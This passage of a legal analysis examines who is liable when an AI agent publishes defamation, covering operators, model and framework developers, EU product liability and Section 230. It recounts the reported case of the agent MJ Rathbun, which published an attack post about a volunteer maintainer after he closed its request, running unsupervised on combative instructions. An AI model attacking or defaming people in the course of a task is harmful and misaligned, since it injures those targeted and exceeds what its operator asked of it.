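An operator who orders a false accusation can't avoid liability by having an agent write it. *Scott v. Hull*, an Ohio appeals decision from 1970, quotes the general rule that anyone who "requests, procures, or aids or abets" a defamatory publication is liable along with the publisher.

How much an operator's instruction proves depends on its wording. An operator who wrote "say he takes bribes", knowing that he didn't, would have acted with actual malice. An instruction to "write something harsh about the man who closed your request" shows only that the operator chose the target. It would still be good evidence of negligence if the operator didn't read the result, because software known to make things up had been told to attack a named person.

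Shambaugh put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%. That is well below the usual civil standard of proof, so by his own estimate he would lose this claim unless a lawsuit produced new evidence. The obvious place to look for it would be the messages the operator sent in the hours before the post.

### Writing a combative personality file

If nobody ordered the attack, Shambaugh could argue that the operator had set up an agent that was likely to attack people. The copy of the SOUL.md file on The Shamblog includes the instructions "Stop hedging" and "Commit to a take". For a defamation claim, these may matter more than "Don't stand down" and the line about being a programming god, which most commentary has focused on. Words like "perhaps" and "it looks as if" help readers see that a writer is guessing, so an agent that avoids them is more likely to present its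 guesses as facts.

The operator could cite other lines in the file, such as "Charm over cruelty", as an attempt to keep the agent civil. But those lines concern the agent's tone, not the accuracy of its posts.

A better defence is that the file was mild. Shambaugh thought it unremarkable, and a blogger he quotes, Theahura, called it "a very tame configuration" that never told the agent to be malicious. That is worrying for anyone who runs an agent, but it helps this operator in court because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time, and Shambaugh described the attack as the first of its kind. An operator who used the same file today would have a weaker defence.

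It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines. The file includes an instruction for the agent to "tell the user" if it changes the file. If the agent did so, there should be messages announcing the changes, and an operator who read those messages and kept the new lines would be responsible for the lines. If it didn't, the operator could say they never knew about the changes. Shambaugh could reply that anyone who lets software rewrite its own instructions should check them periodically.

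Canadian law may make this kind of claim easier. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, the lawyers Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) suggest that someone who gives an agent certain roles and objectives, or fails to add safeguards, might count as having aided its defamatory posts. A Canadian plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, so it would matter less that the file's instructions were mild. The lawyers' suggestion is a prediction about what courts could do, and the article cites no Canadian defamation ruling against an agent's operator.

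### Letting the agent post unread

When the agent reported new comments, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was already bringing disputes to a human before replying, at least sometimes, and the operator told it to stop.

The operator could easily have reviewed the posts, since an 1,100-word post takes about five minutes to read. The website's files were on GitHub, which can hold a proposed change until someone approves it, so the operator could have let routine coding reports through and held anything that named a person for review. They could also have told the agent not to write about people at all. That would hardly have hindered an agent whose job was to fix bugs, though it wouldn't work for the home repair website, whose posts are about named tradespeople.

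The operator might argue that reading the draft would not have exposed the falsehoods, because they would have had to compare the post with Shambaugh's own write-up of the task to see what was wrong with the hypocrisy charge. Fault in defamation concerns care about the truth, so the fact that a careful person would have found the post rude isn't enough to establish it.

This objection has some force, but anyone who read the post would have seen software describing the private motives of a man it had never dealt with before. That should have made them doubt the rest, including the personal details. A careful person who couldn't check those details would have left them out. The operator also couldn't avoid liability by saying they would have approved the post anyway, because the test is what a reasonable person would have done.

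This is Shambaugh's strongest claim. It relies mainly on conduct that the operator has described in writing, and he could win it without proving who wrote the personality file or finding a secret order. It assumes that a court would treat him as a private figure. If he had to prove actual malice, the operator's statement that "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting" would help their defense more than hurt it.

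The case would probably depend on what the agent had told its operator before it published. If it reported that Shambaugh had closed its request and the operator gave the usual answer, the operator would have approved a response to a named person, in a dispute they knew about, without reading it. The operator's position would be almost as bad if they had already seen the agent quarrel with other maintainers. But if the agent had posted only dull progress reports and never mentioned Shambaugh, a jury might think it reasonable for a hobbyist to let it blog. The operator's statement describes how they usually replied, but not what they said that day.

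### Leaving the post up

Shambaugh could also sue over what happened after publication. Section 577(2) of the Restatement makes a person liable if they know of defamatory material on property they control and "intentionally and unreasonably" fail to remove it. The rule covers land and "chattels" (movable property), which can include a computer. It doesn't require owners to go looking for defamatory material.

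In *Thomas J. Tacket v. General Motors Corporation*, Easterbrook (1987) applied the rule to two signs in an Indiana factory. Workers suspected Tacket, a night superintendent, of profiting from a contract for wooden crates. Someone put up a 30-foot sign that read "TACKET TACKET WHAT A RACKET". It came down after two or three days, but a smaller stencilled sign replaced it and stayed for seven or eight months.

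Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, treated leaving a sign up as a way of adopting what it says. He held that no reasonable jury could find that General Motors had adopted the large sign, because a big organisation needs a few days to remove a sign. But a jury could find that it had adopted the small one, which was at eye level in a main passage that managers used every day, and which Tacket said he had asked the maintenance superintendent to remove. Easterbrook doubted that this reasoning applied to a toilet wall, since readers don't take graffiti there as the owner's view and constant repainting is expensive. In *Scott v. Hull*, the Ohio court refused to hold owners liable for graffiti they had not removed.

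MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack before making a statement. Six days is much closer to three days than to eight months, but one person who controls a blog can delete a post in a minute without waiting for managers to approve it.

The bigger obstacle is that section 577(2) may not apply to a defendant's own words. In *National Police Association, Inc. v. Gannett Co., Inc.* (2023), a charity sued over news stories reporting that police departments had called its fundraising letters deceptive. It argued that the publishers defamed it again by leaving the stories online after it complained. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Tacket*, disagreed. It held that section 577(2) covers material that someone else puts on the defendant's property, and that the single publication rule, which treats a web post as published once, protected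 the publishers' own articles.

Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, argues for the opposite result. He imagines two reporters who are about to accuse the wrong woman of mistreating a pupil. She leaves both a voicemail with proof that they have the wrong person. One hears it before posting her story and posts it anyway, while the other hears it afterwards and leaves his story up. Volokh sees no good reason to hold only the first reporter liable, because both are now knowingly spreading the same falsehood.

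The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty to Correct Your Own Libelous Posts* responds to the single publication rule by arguing that a libel claim can't begin until the plaintiff has every element of it, including fault. If the publisher first learns the truth in August, the claim begins in August. This is a sensible reading of a rule meant to prevent repeated and very late lawsuits, but the article acknowledges that the few courts to consider the issue have mostly disagreed.

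An AI agent's post is hard to classify under these rules. If the agent is a tool, the post is the operator's own statement, and *Gannett* is an obstacle for Shambaugh. If the operator argues that the agent acted on its own, the post looks more like a sign that a stranger put on the operator's wall, and section 577(2) applies to such signs. That argument would be risky for the operator, though it might also support a claim of immunity as a "user" under Section 230.

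A 2010 Idaho case, *Cornelius v. Deluca*, may offer the closest comparison. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the court suggested that a defendant could be liable for keeping a post up after learning that its agent had written it. The court used "agent" in its ordinary legal sense, so Shambaugh would be asking a court to extend the case to software.

He would also have to show when the operator learned what was in the post. The operator knew about the "negative feedback" early enough to tell the agent to "act more professional", but they don't say in their statement whether they opened the post then. They used the blog to follow the agent's work, and the agent's apology appeared there soon after the post. They plainly knew about the post by the sixth day, when they denied having ordered it.

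Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* reports that the attack post was later removed, so the date of its removal would matter too. Volokh would let a publisher keep a post up with a prominent correction at the top. The agent apologized in a separate post, so someone who followed a link straight to the attack might never have seen the apology.

This claim is weaker than the one about supervision, because Shambaugh would have to persuade a court to depart from *Gannett*. It would also cover only the harm done after the operator knew. In *Tacket*, Easterbrook warned that it might be impossible to separate the damage done by the small sign from that done by the rumours and the larger sign. Shambaugh would have the same difficulty, since much of the argument over the post happened in the first few days.

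### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An operator facing any of these claims may try to blame the agent. The best-known decision on that argument comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to the page it linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

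Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of an argument that the airline never explained, though it is often attributed to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

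Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not defamation, so he had to show that he relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. Shambaugh didn't rely on anything the agent wrote, and his complaint is about what other people might believe. The decision also doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia. But Reingold and colleagues think a Canadian court could extend it to defamation.

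*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is less useful as a guide to fault. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, although he had no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it. He based the finding on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. An American libel plaintiff is unlikely to prove fault so easily, as *Walters v. OpenAI* showed.

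### Laws against blaming the AI

California adopted a similar principle in Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it would cover an agent like MJ Rathbun.

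The law still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the *comparative fault* of others (their share of the blame). TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude this evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. It said plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

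AB 316 would therefore help Shambaugh less than its purpose suggests, even if California law governed his case. The operator couldn't plead that MJ Rathbun had caused the harm autonomously, but could still testify that they gave no order and had no reason to expect an attack, because that evidence concerns fault and foreseeability. They could also blame the company whose model wrote the post, but because they had switched between several models, they would first have to work out which one wrote it.

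Other states offer a defamation plaintiff even less:

- **Utah.** Under the Utah Code, it is no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement". But this applies only to statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces, and an ordinary libel suit doesn't depend on any of those.
- **Texas.** The state's AI governance act, also in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private plaintiffs no right to sue under it.
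- **Vermont.** The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026), as introduced, would bar the same defence as California's law in suits against those who developed or used the AI.
- **Rhode Island.** A bill introduced in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), would add a section on liability for injuries involving AI.

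## Developers of models and agent software

The roofer might prefer to sue the companies that supplied the website owner's technology, since they are easier to find than many operators and more likely to be able to pay. But these companies didn't choose her as a subject or connect the agent to the blog. Whether one of them published the accusation depends largely on how much of the process it ran.

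### Four kinds of developer

Suppose the website owner subscribes to an agent that one company runs entirely. He types in a goal and connects his blog, then the company's model writes the post and its software publishes it. The company would struggle to deny that it was a publisher, because it generated the post and sent it to the blog, could have checked it first, and could stop the agent from repeating the accusation once the roofer complained. Its position is close to Google's in *Starbuck v. Google*, except that the website owner picked the topic and supplied the blog. That probably makes him a publisher too, but it doesn't excuse the company, because a defamatory statement can have several publishers.

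Suppose a developer only sells access to its model. The owner runs OpenClaw on his own machine, and only the model runs on the developer's servers. The model still generated the accusation, but from material the developer didn't choose. The developer could have refused the request or filtered the reply. It might have been able to tell that the text was about to be published, because the reply includes the call to the blogging tool. If the roofer complains, the developer can close the owner's account or block her name, but it can't take down the post.

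It is unclear whether the model developer has published anything. A freelancer who sends a website a false article can be liable when the site runs it, while the maker of a printing press isn't liable for what its customers print. The developer resembles the freelancer because it supplied the words, but nobody at the company wrote or read them, and they went only to the owner's software. Text that only machines have read is probably unpublished, so the roofer would have to argue that the developer shared responsibility for the later publication on the blog. The Restatement's phrase "by a negligent act" could support that argument, but no American court appears to have accepted it against a model developer.

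The argument is much weaker against a developer that has released its model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computer. The agent's owner, or someone else before the owner downloaded it, may have changed the model's behaviour, and the developer never sees the owner's instructions or the post. The developer could have prevented the accusation only before it released the weights. After a complaint, it can improve its next model, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

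The developers of free agent software such as OpenClaw didn't supply the wording, though their default instructions may have influenced it. They wrote the code that posted the model's output to the blog. They could have made the software ask for approval before posting, though the owner could have disabled or removed that step. If the person defamed complains, they can change the default in the next version, but the change only takes effect if the owner installs it. They are much like the maker of a printing press, except that their software starts by itself every half hour.

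### Negligent and defective design

The roofer's better argument against most of these developers is that their design was defective. Dickinson argues that the creator of a language model can be liable for defamation if a defective design caused the publication. On this view, a design is not defective if no better one was available at the time, so a developer that used the best known design would not be liable for an error nobody had told it about.

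In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh had already defended his proposed negligence claims over AI design by comparing them to claims over badly designed products. In the roofer's case, the missing precaution might be training the model not to report a conviction without a source. In a claim against the framework developer, it might be a default setting that holds back any post accusing a named person of a crime.

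American product liability law distinguishes between manufacturing defects and design defects. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, however careful it was. For a design defect, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which Dickinson notes is close to proving negligence. The roofer would have to claim a design defect, because nothing went wrong in making the owner's copy of the model, which is identical to everyone else's. This is true even though an invented conviction may seem like the cracked bottle, since it is one bad item from a process that usually works.

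She would also have to show that her alternative was worth adopting. A model built not to mention crimes would never have libelled her in this way, but it would be useless to a court reporter. Requiring the model to cite a source is a better proposal, though it might cite a page about another woman with the same name.

Volokh doubts that the analogy extends very far. In a post on Reason, he points out that a reporter can take extra care over a particular story and knows when the subject is a public official, while an AI company might not be able to take such care and its AI may not reliably recognize an official. These objections are less persuasive for agents that can search the web, because they can look up a court record before making an accusation and can usually find out whether someone is famous. But a developer that only sells model access depends on the operator to provide the search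 tool.

A developer would probably defend its design by pointing to industry practice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the English *Bolam* rule, under which professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. American courts defer less to industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although few tugs had them, because an entire industry can lag. The roofer would still need an expert to explain how the developer's design fell short.

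### Obstacles to a design claim

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) finds many obstacles to holding companies liable for what their models write. One is Section 230, if it covers a model's output. Others come from tort law, especially if the developer isn't a publisher and the plaintiff has to sue for ordinary negligence or product liability instead of defamation.

Both of those claims mainly protect people from physical injury and damage to their property. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Language models fit that definition poorly, and it is a particular problem for claims over free software. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that product liability almost certainly doesn't apply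 to a model whose developer released the weights without a commercial motive. It might apply if the developer gave the model away to boost the rest of its business.

Ordinary negligence has no such limit, but it gives little protection against financial loss. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report. The lender couldn't recover the money from the accountants because it had no contract or other special relationship with them. The roofer's cancelled contracts are also a financial loss, and she has no relationship with the model developer.

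Some courts have considered a general duty to avoid injuring people's reputations. According to an article that Ramakrishnan cites, courts that allow negligence claims based on this duty do so when the harm comes from something other than a communication, and reject claims that merely duplicate defamation. This could leave the roofer with no claim against the developer. The developer could argue that her negligence suit is really about defamation, and that a defamation suit would fail because the developer published nothing, and a court might accept both arguments.

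A developer would also blame the operator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses the defence that a later act broke the chain of causation, and would allow it only where a user got around a model's safeguards by sophisticated means. The website owner simply let the agent post without reviewing its text, which the framework was designed to allow. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), someone else's act doesn't end a defendant's liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. That would help the roofer against a framework developer whose software posts without approval by default. It would help her less against a model developer if the owner had retrained the model to write accusations it would otherwise have refused.

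The roofer must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the post. If she says the developer tested the model too little, she has to show that more testing would have prevented the accusation. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable without fault because models are too opaque for plaintiffs to prove this. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

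Causation is easier to prove against the framework developer than against the model developer, because an approval step would have stopped the post unless the owner approved it. To test causation for the model developer, an expert could run the original request many times through the old model and one with the proposed safeguard, and compare how often each model's output includes a made-up conviction. This would require the original request, which might survive only in the owner's files or the developer's logs.

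### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from a lawsuit over a death rather than a defamation case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

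According to Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway treated the app as a product only for claims based on defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools. Ramakrishnan says the ruling held that chatbots are products, which is a broader claim than the quoted passage supports. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds that most courts have likewise examined individual features.

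This distinction hurts the roofer's claim against the model developer, because a false sentence about a conviction is plainly an expression. It helps her more against the framework developer, because a missing approval step is a feature of the software, much like a missing age check. Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The roofer would face the same problem, since the missing approval step matters to her only because of what the agent wrote. She would also have to persuade a court to extend the ruling from a death to a damaged reputation.

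The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman is surely right to reply that stringing words together is the definition of speech.

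A libel plaintiff can accept that AI output is speech, because defamation has historically fallen outside the First Amendment's protection, as a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, observes. But the Constitution requires proof of fault, so the roofer could face a constitutional objection after suing for product liability to avoid that requirement. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure who sues over a parody for emotional distress, rather than libel, must still prove actual malice. A court might apply the same reasoning to a private plaintiff who relabels a libel claim, at least on a matter of public concern.

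A developer that invokes free speech by claiming a model's output as its own speech would find it harder to tell the roofer that it had published nothing. An article in Lawfare argues that the output is indirectly the company's speech, because the company chooses the training data and safeguards that shape it. In *Garcia* the companies relied instead on users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Goldman notes that this argument avoided taking a position on who was publishing them.

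Google's role in the case most resembles that of a company selling model access. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had made a component of the app. Under the rule the court applied, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped build the component into a product and doing so made the product defective. Merely making technology public wouldn't have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had also contributed intellectual property and supplied computing power that the app couldn't have run without.

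Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other people build with it. The order is narrower in one respect, because a developer that sells the website owner the same access as everyone else hasn't helped him connect the model to his blog. The developer could still be liable if a court found the model itself defective.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. That claim required Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it, and under the order, "generic, routine business services" don't count as substantial assistance. Selling model access on standard terms would normally be routine. The developer would be more likely to be liable if it had seen the roofer's proof and helped the owner keep the same agent running while it repeated the accusation.

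No jury or appeals court reviewed these rulings. The parties settled in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. In April the court extended the deadline, and in June the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) rejected a law firm's claim to part of the fees. The free-speech argument has since come up again in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to defend its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

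### A wider duty of care and a malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law so that it covers more of the harm AI agents do. To show the problem with the present rules, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts making predictions about the market, and a listener loses money by following them. Under existing law, the trader owes the listener nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. The law would treat a developer the same way if its model defrauded someone, even though the developer built the model and shaped its behavior.

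The proposed duty would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. A developer that took reasonable care would not be liable. Ramakrishnan offers several reasons for the duty, including AI companies' promises to governments and the close connection between a developer and its agent's behaviour. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some support. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against a bank over an employee's fraud, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk.

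Ramakrishnan's examples include fraud and false imprisonment, not libel. Libel fits the proposal a little awkwardly, because a private person can already sue a publisher who was merely negligent. But someone who deliberately made up a fraud conviction would have committed a serious wrong, so the duty could plausibly extend to the roofer. It would help her most against a developer that sold model access or released weights, since such a developer may not count as a publisher. A public figure would still have to prove actual malice.

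Ramakrishnan's second proposal would let a plaintiff take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless, provided the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The jury could still decide in the developer's favour, though a more aggressive version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

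This might have helped Walters, who had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Ramakrishnan points out that such evidence is hard to get because many experts who could explain it have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

The comparison with the barrel is less convincing when a model invents a conviction. Barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, but language models still make things up after their developers have worked hard to prevent it. Ramakrishnan's examples are more extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. If every false accusation counted as a malfunction, almost every victim could get to a jury, and developers would come closer to being liable for every error, a standard the judge in *Walters* rejected.

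MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh is a better candidate. Few people would expect a coding agent to research a volunteer and publish an attack on him because he closed its request. But the agent's instructions told it not to back down, so the developer could argue that the model did roughly what its operator asked.

### Contracts between developers and operators

Developers can use contracts to pass some of the cost to operators. A *usage policy* might forbid the website owner from defaming anyone and require him to review what the model writes. The owner might also agree to an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a court then orders the model developer to pay the roofer $60,000, the developer can demand that money from the owner. A large customer might instead negotiate for the developer to indemnify it. Under either arrangement, the indemnified party can recover only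 what the other party is able to pay.

These contracts don't bind the roofer, because she never agreed to them. The developer can't hold her to an arbitration clause or a cap on damages, and if she wins, it must pay her whether or not the owner reimburses it. Similarly, the "as is" terms and liability disclaimers usually found in open-source licences may protect OpenClaw's developers from a disappointed user, but not from a stranger the software has harmed. The roofer normally can't enforce the usage policy, since the developer and the owner didn't make their contract for her benefit.

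The terms may still matter as evidence. The developer would say that it told the owner to review the agent's posts and had reason to expect that he would. The roofer could answer that the ban on defamation in the terms shows the developer knew its model might defame people. Her reply would be especially strong if the developer also advertised the model for agents that work unattended.

State law also affects who bears the loss. Suppose a jury awards the plaintiff $100,000 and puts 80% of the blame on the owner and 20% on the developer. In a state with *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full amount from the developer, which must then seek the owner's share from him. Many states limit that rule, and in some she could collect only $20,000 from the developer. If the owner is bankrupt or anonymous, she may never collect the other $80,000 there.

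### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a point American courts are still arguing about. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect volunteers who write an agent framework. A company that builds their code into a paid product can still be liable for defects in it.

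But the directive doesn't cover reputational harm as such. It compensates individuals for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, say that purely economic loss and invasions of privacy don't by themselves trigger liability. So a European roofer who lost customers over an invented conviction would have no claim under it for lost income or damage to her reputation.

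The roofer might have a claim if the post made her ill, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, but she would have to show that the software was defective, not merely that the text was false. Under the recitals, information is not a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, a newspaper column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An agent's developer would argue that a false blog post is no different, and the roofer would have to reply that the defect was in the software that wrote and posted it.

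The directive leaves other legal claims intact, so she could still sue under her country's defamation or negligence law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in some of those claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

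## Hosting platforms and Section 230 in the United States

The roofer could also sue the company that hosts the website owner's blog. The company is easy to find, can probably afford to pay her, and can delete the post. But in the United States she would almost certainly lose because of Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, even if she had sent the company proof that the accusation was false.

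### The three requirements

Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said a defendant must show that it provides or uses such a service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another information content provider.

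Most websites easily meet the first requirement. *Section 230*, a guide for the US Congress (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), lists Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist among the services that courts have found to meet it, along with web hosts and libraries. The third is the difficult one for AI agents. The statute defines an "information content provider" as a "person or entity" that is at least partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

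Suppose a human customer falsely writes on a review site that the roofer has a conviction for fraud. She can sue the customer but not the site, because the site provides the service, a libel claim would treat it as a publisher, and the customer supplied the words. Section 230 has exceptions for matters such as federal crimes and intellectual property, but none for libel, which is a state-law claim.

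Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). A New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of an anonymous user's accusations against a brokerage because the service moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that incentive, and section 230(c)(2) separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The blog's host is therefore normally protected whether it deletes the post about the roofer or leaves it up.

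### Complaints to the host

The leading case on complaints is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted messages on AOL that advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the messages but received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL, but similar messages kept appearing.

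Zeran argued that AOL became liable once it knew about the messages. The common law gave him some support, since a bookshop can be liable for a libel in its stock only if it knows or has reason to know about it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that such liability still treats the service as a publisher, so Section 230 barred it. The court reasoned that if every complaint created a risk of liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly or delete the post. Anyone who disliked a post could then get it removed by complaining.

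Other courts have widely followed *Zeran*, though Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that they have read the statute too broadly and that it may not protect a distributor that knows what it is distributing. For now, a blogging service doesn't have to delete a libel after a complaint, even though a tavern owner may have to remove one from his wall. The roofer's court search showing no conviction therefore has no legal effect on the host, although it could be important evidence against the website owner.

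The roofer might have a claim if the host broke a promise to her. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman said a Yahoo employee had promised to remove fake profiles of her posted by a former boyfriend, and that Yahoo then did nothing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 didn't bar a claim based on the promise. If an employee of the blog's host told the roofer the post would be gone by Friday, and she relied on that, she could try the same argument.

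Section 230 immunity doesn't depend on whether the victim can find the author. Nobody identified the person who posted Zeran's number, and AOL was still immune. Shambaugh could have the same problem with GitHub, which hosted the files for MJ Rathbun's website. GitHub wouldn't become liable for the attack just because the agent's operator is anonymous.

### When a platform helps to create the content

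A platform can lose its protection by contributing to what makes a post unlawful, which lawyers call *material contribution*. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding flatmates made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but that it was still immune for what users wrote in an open comments box.

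In the court's example, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message stays immune, but one who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork has created the libel.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a gossip site selected and published users' accusations about a teacher and added its own comments. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her defamation claim, because selecting the posts and commenting on them had not materially contributed to what made them defamatory. A platform that merely featured an agent's post on its front page would have at least as good a defence.

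Besides selecting posts, Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, sends agents a file of instructions that encourages them to take part. General encouragement to post doesn't amount to encouragement to libel someone, so Moltbook probably keeps its immunity. Its position would be weaker if the file instructed agents to expose dishonest tradespeople by name. *Jones* would still help it, because the Sixth Circuit refused to treat encouraging defamatory posts as developing them. But *Jones* involved human users, who can ignore such encouragement, whereas Moltbook's instructions become part of the text from which a model generates the post.

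### Who provided the agent's post?

The blog's host has to show that "another" information content provider supplied the accusation against the roofer. This is easy when a person wrote the accusation, but when an agent wrote it, the provider could be the operator, the model developer or the agent itself, or there may be no provider.

The website owner, as the agent's operator, is the most natural choice. He chose the subject, wrote the instructions and connected the agent to his blog, so he is at least partly responsible for creating the post. The definition doesn't require him to have written the post himself.

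A recent ruling under a federal law against computer hacking supports this. Amazon had used that law to sue Perplexity, whose Comet Assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity because the users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). By the same reasoning, the website owner used a tool to write and post the accusation. But the court limited its ruling to the hacking claims and expressly left tort claims open.

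The roofer could answer that the owner wasn't "responsible" for the false claim of a conviction. The owner asked for posts about tradespeople, and nothing in his instructions called for an accusation of fraud. If the material contribution test applies to him, he may have contributed nothing to what made the post unlawful.

But courts developed that test to decide when a defendant has done enough to lose its own immunity. A host only needs to show that the information came from someone else. Requiring the host to prove that its customer was to blame for the libel would be odd, because the immunity is meant to spare it from investigating.

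The host could also argue that the model developer is a content provider, because it built the system that generated the words. The statute allows for several content providers, since it covers anyone responsible "in part" for the content. If the host is neither the owner nor the developer, it shouldn't need to work out how they share responsibility.

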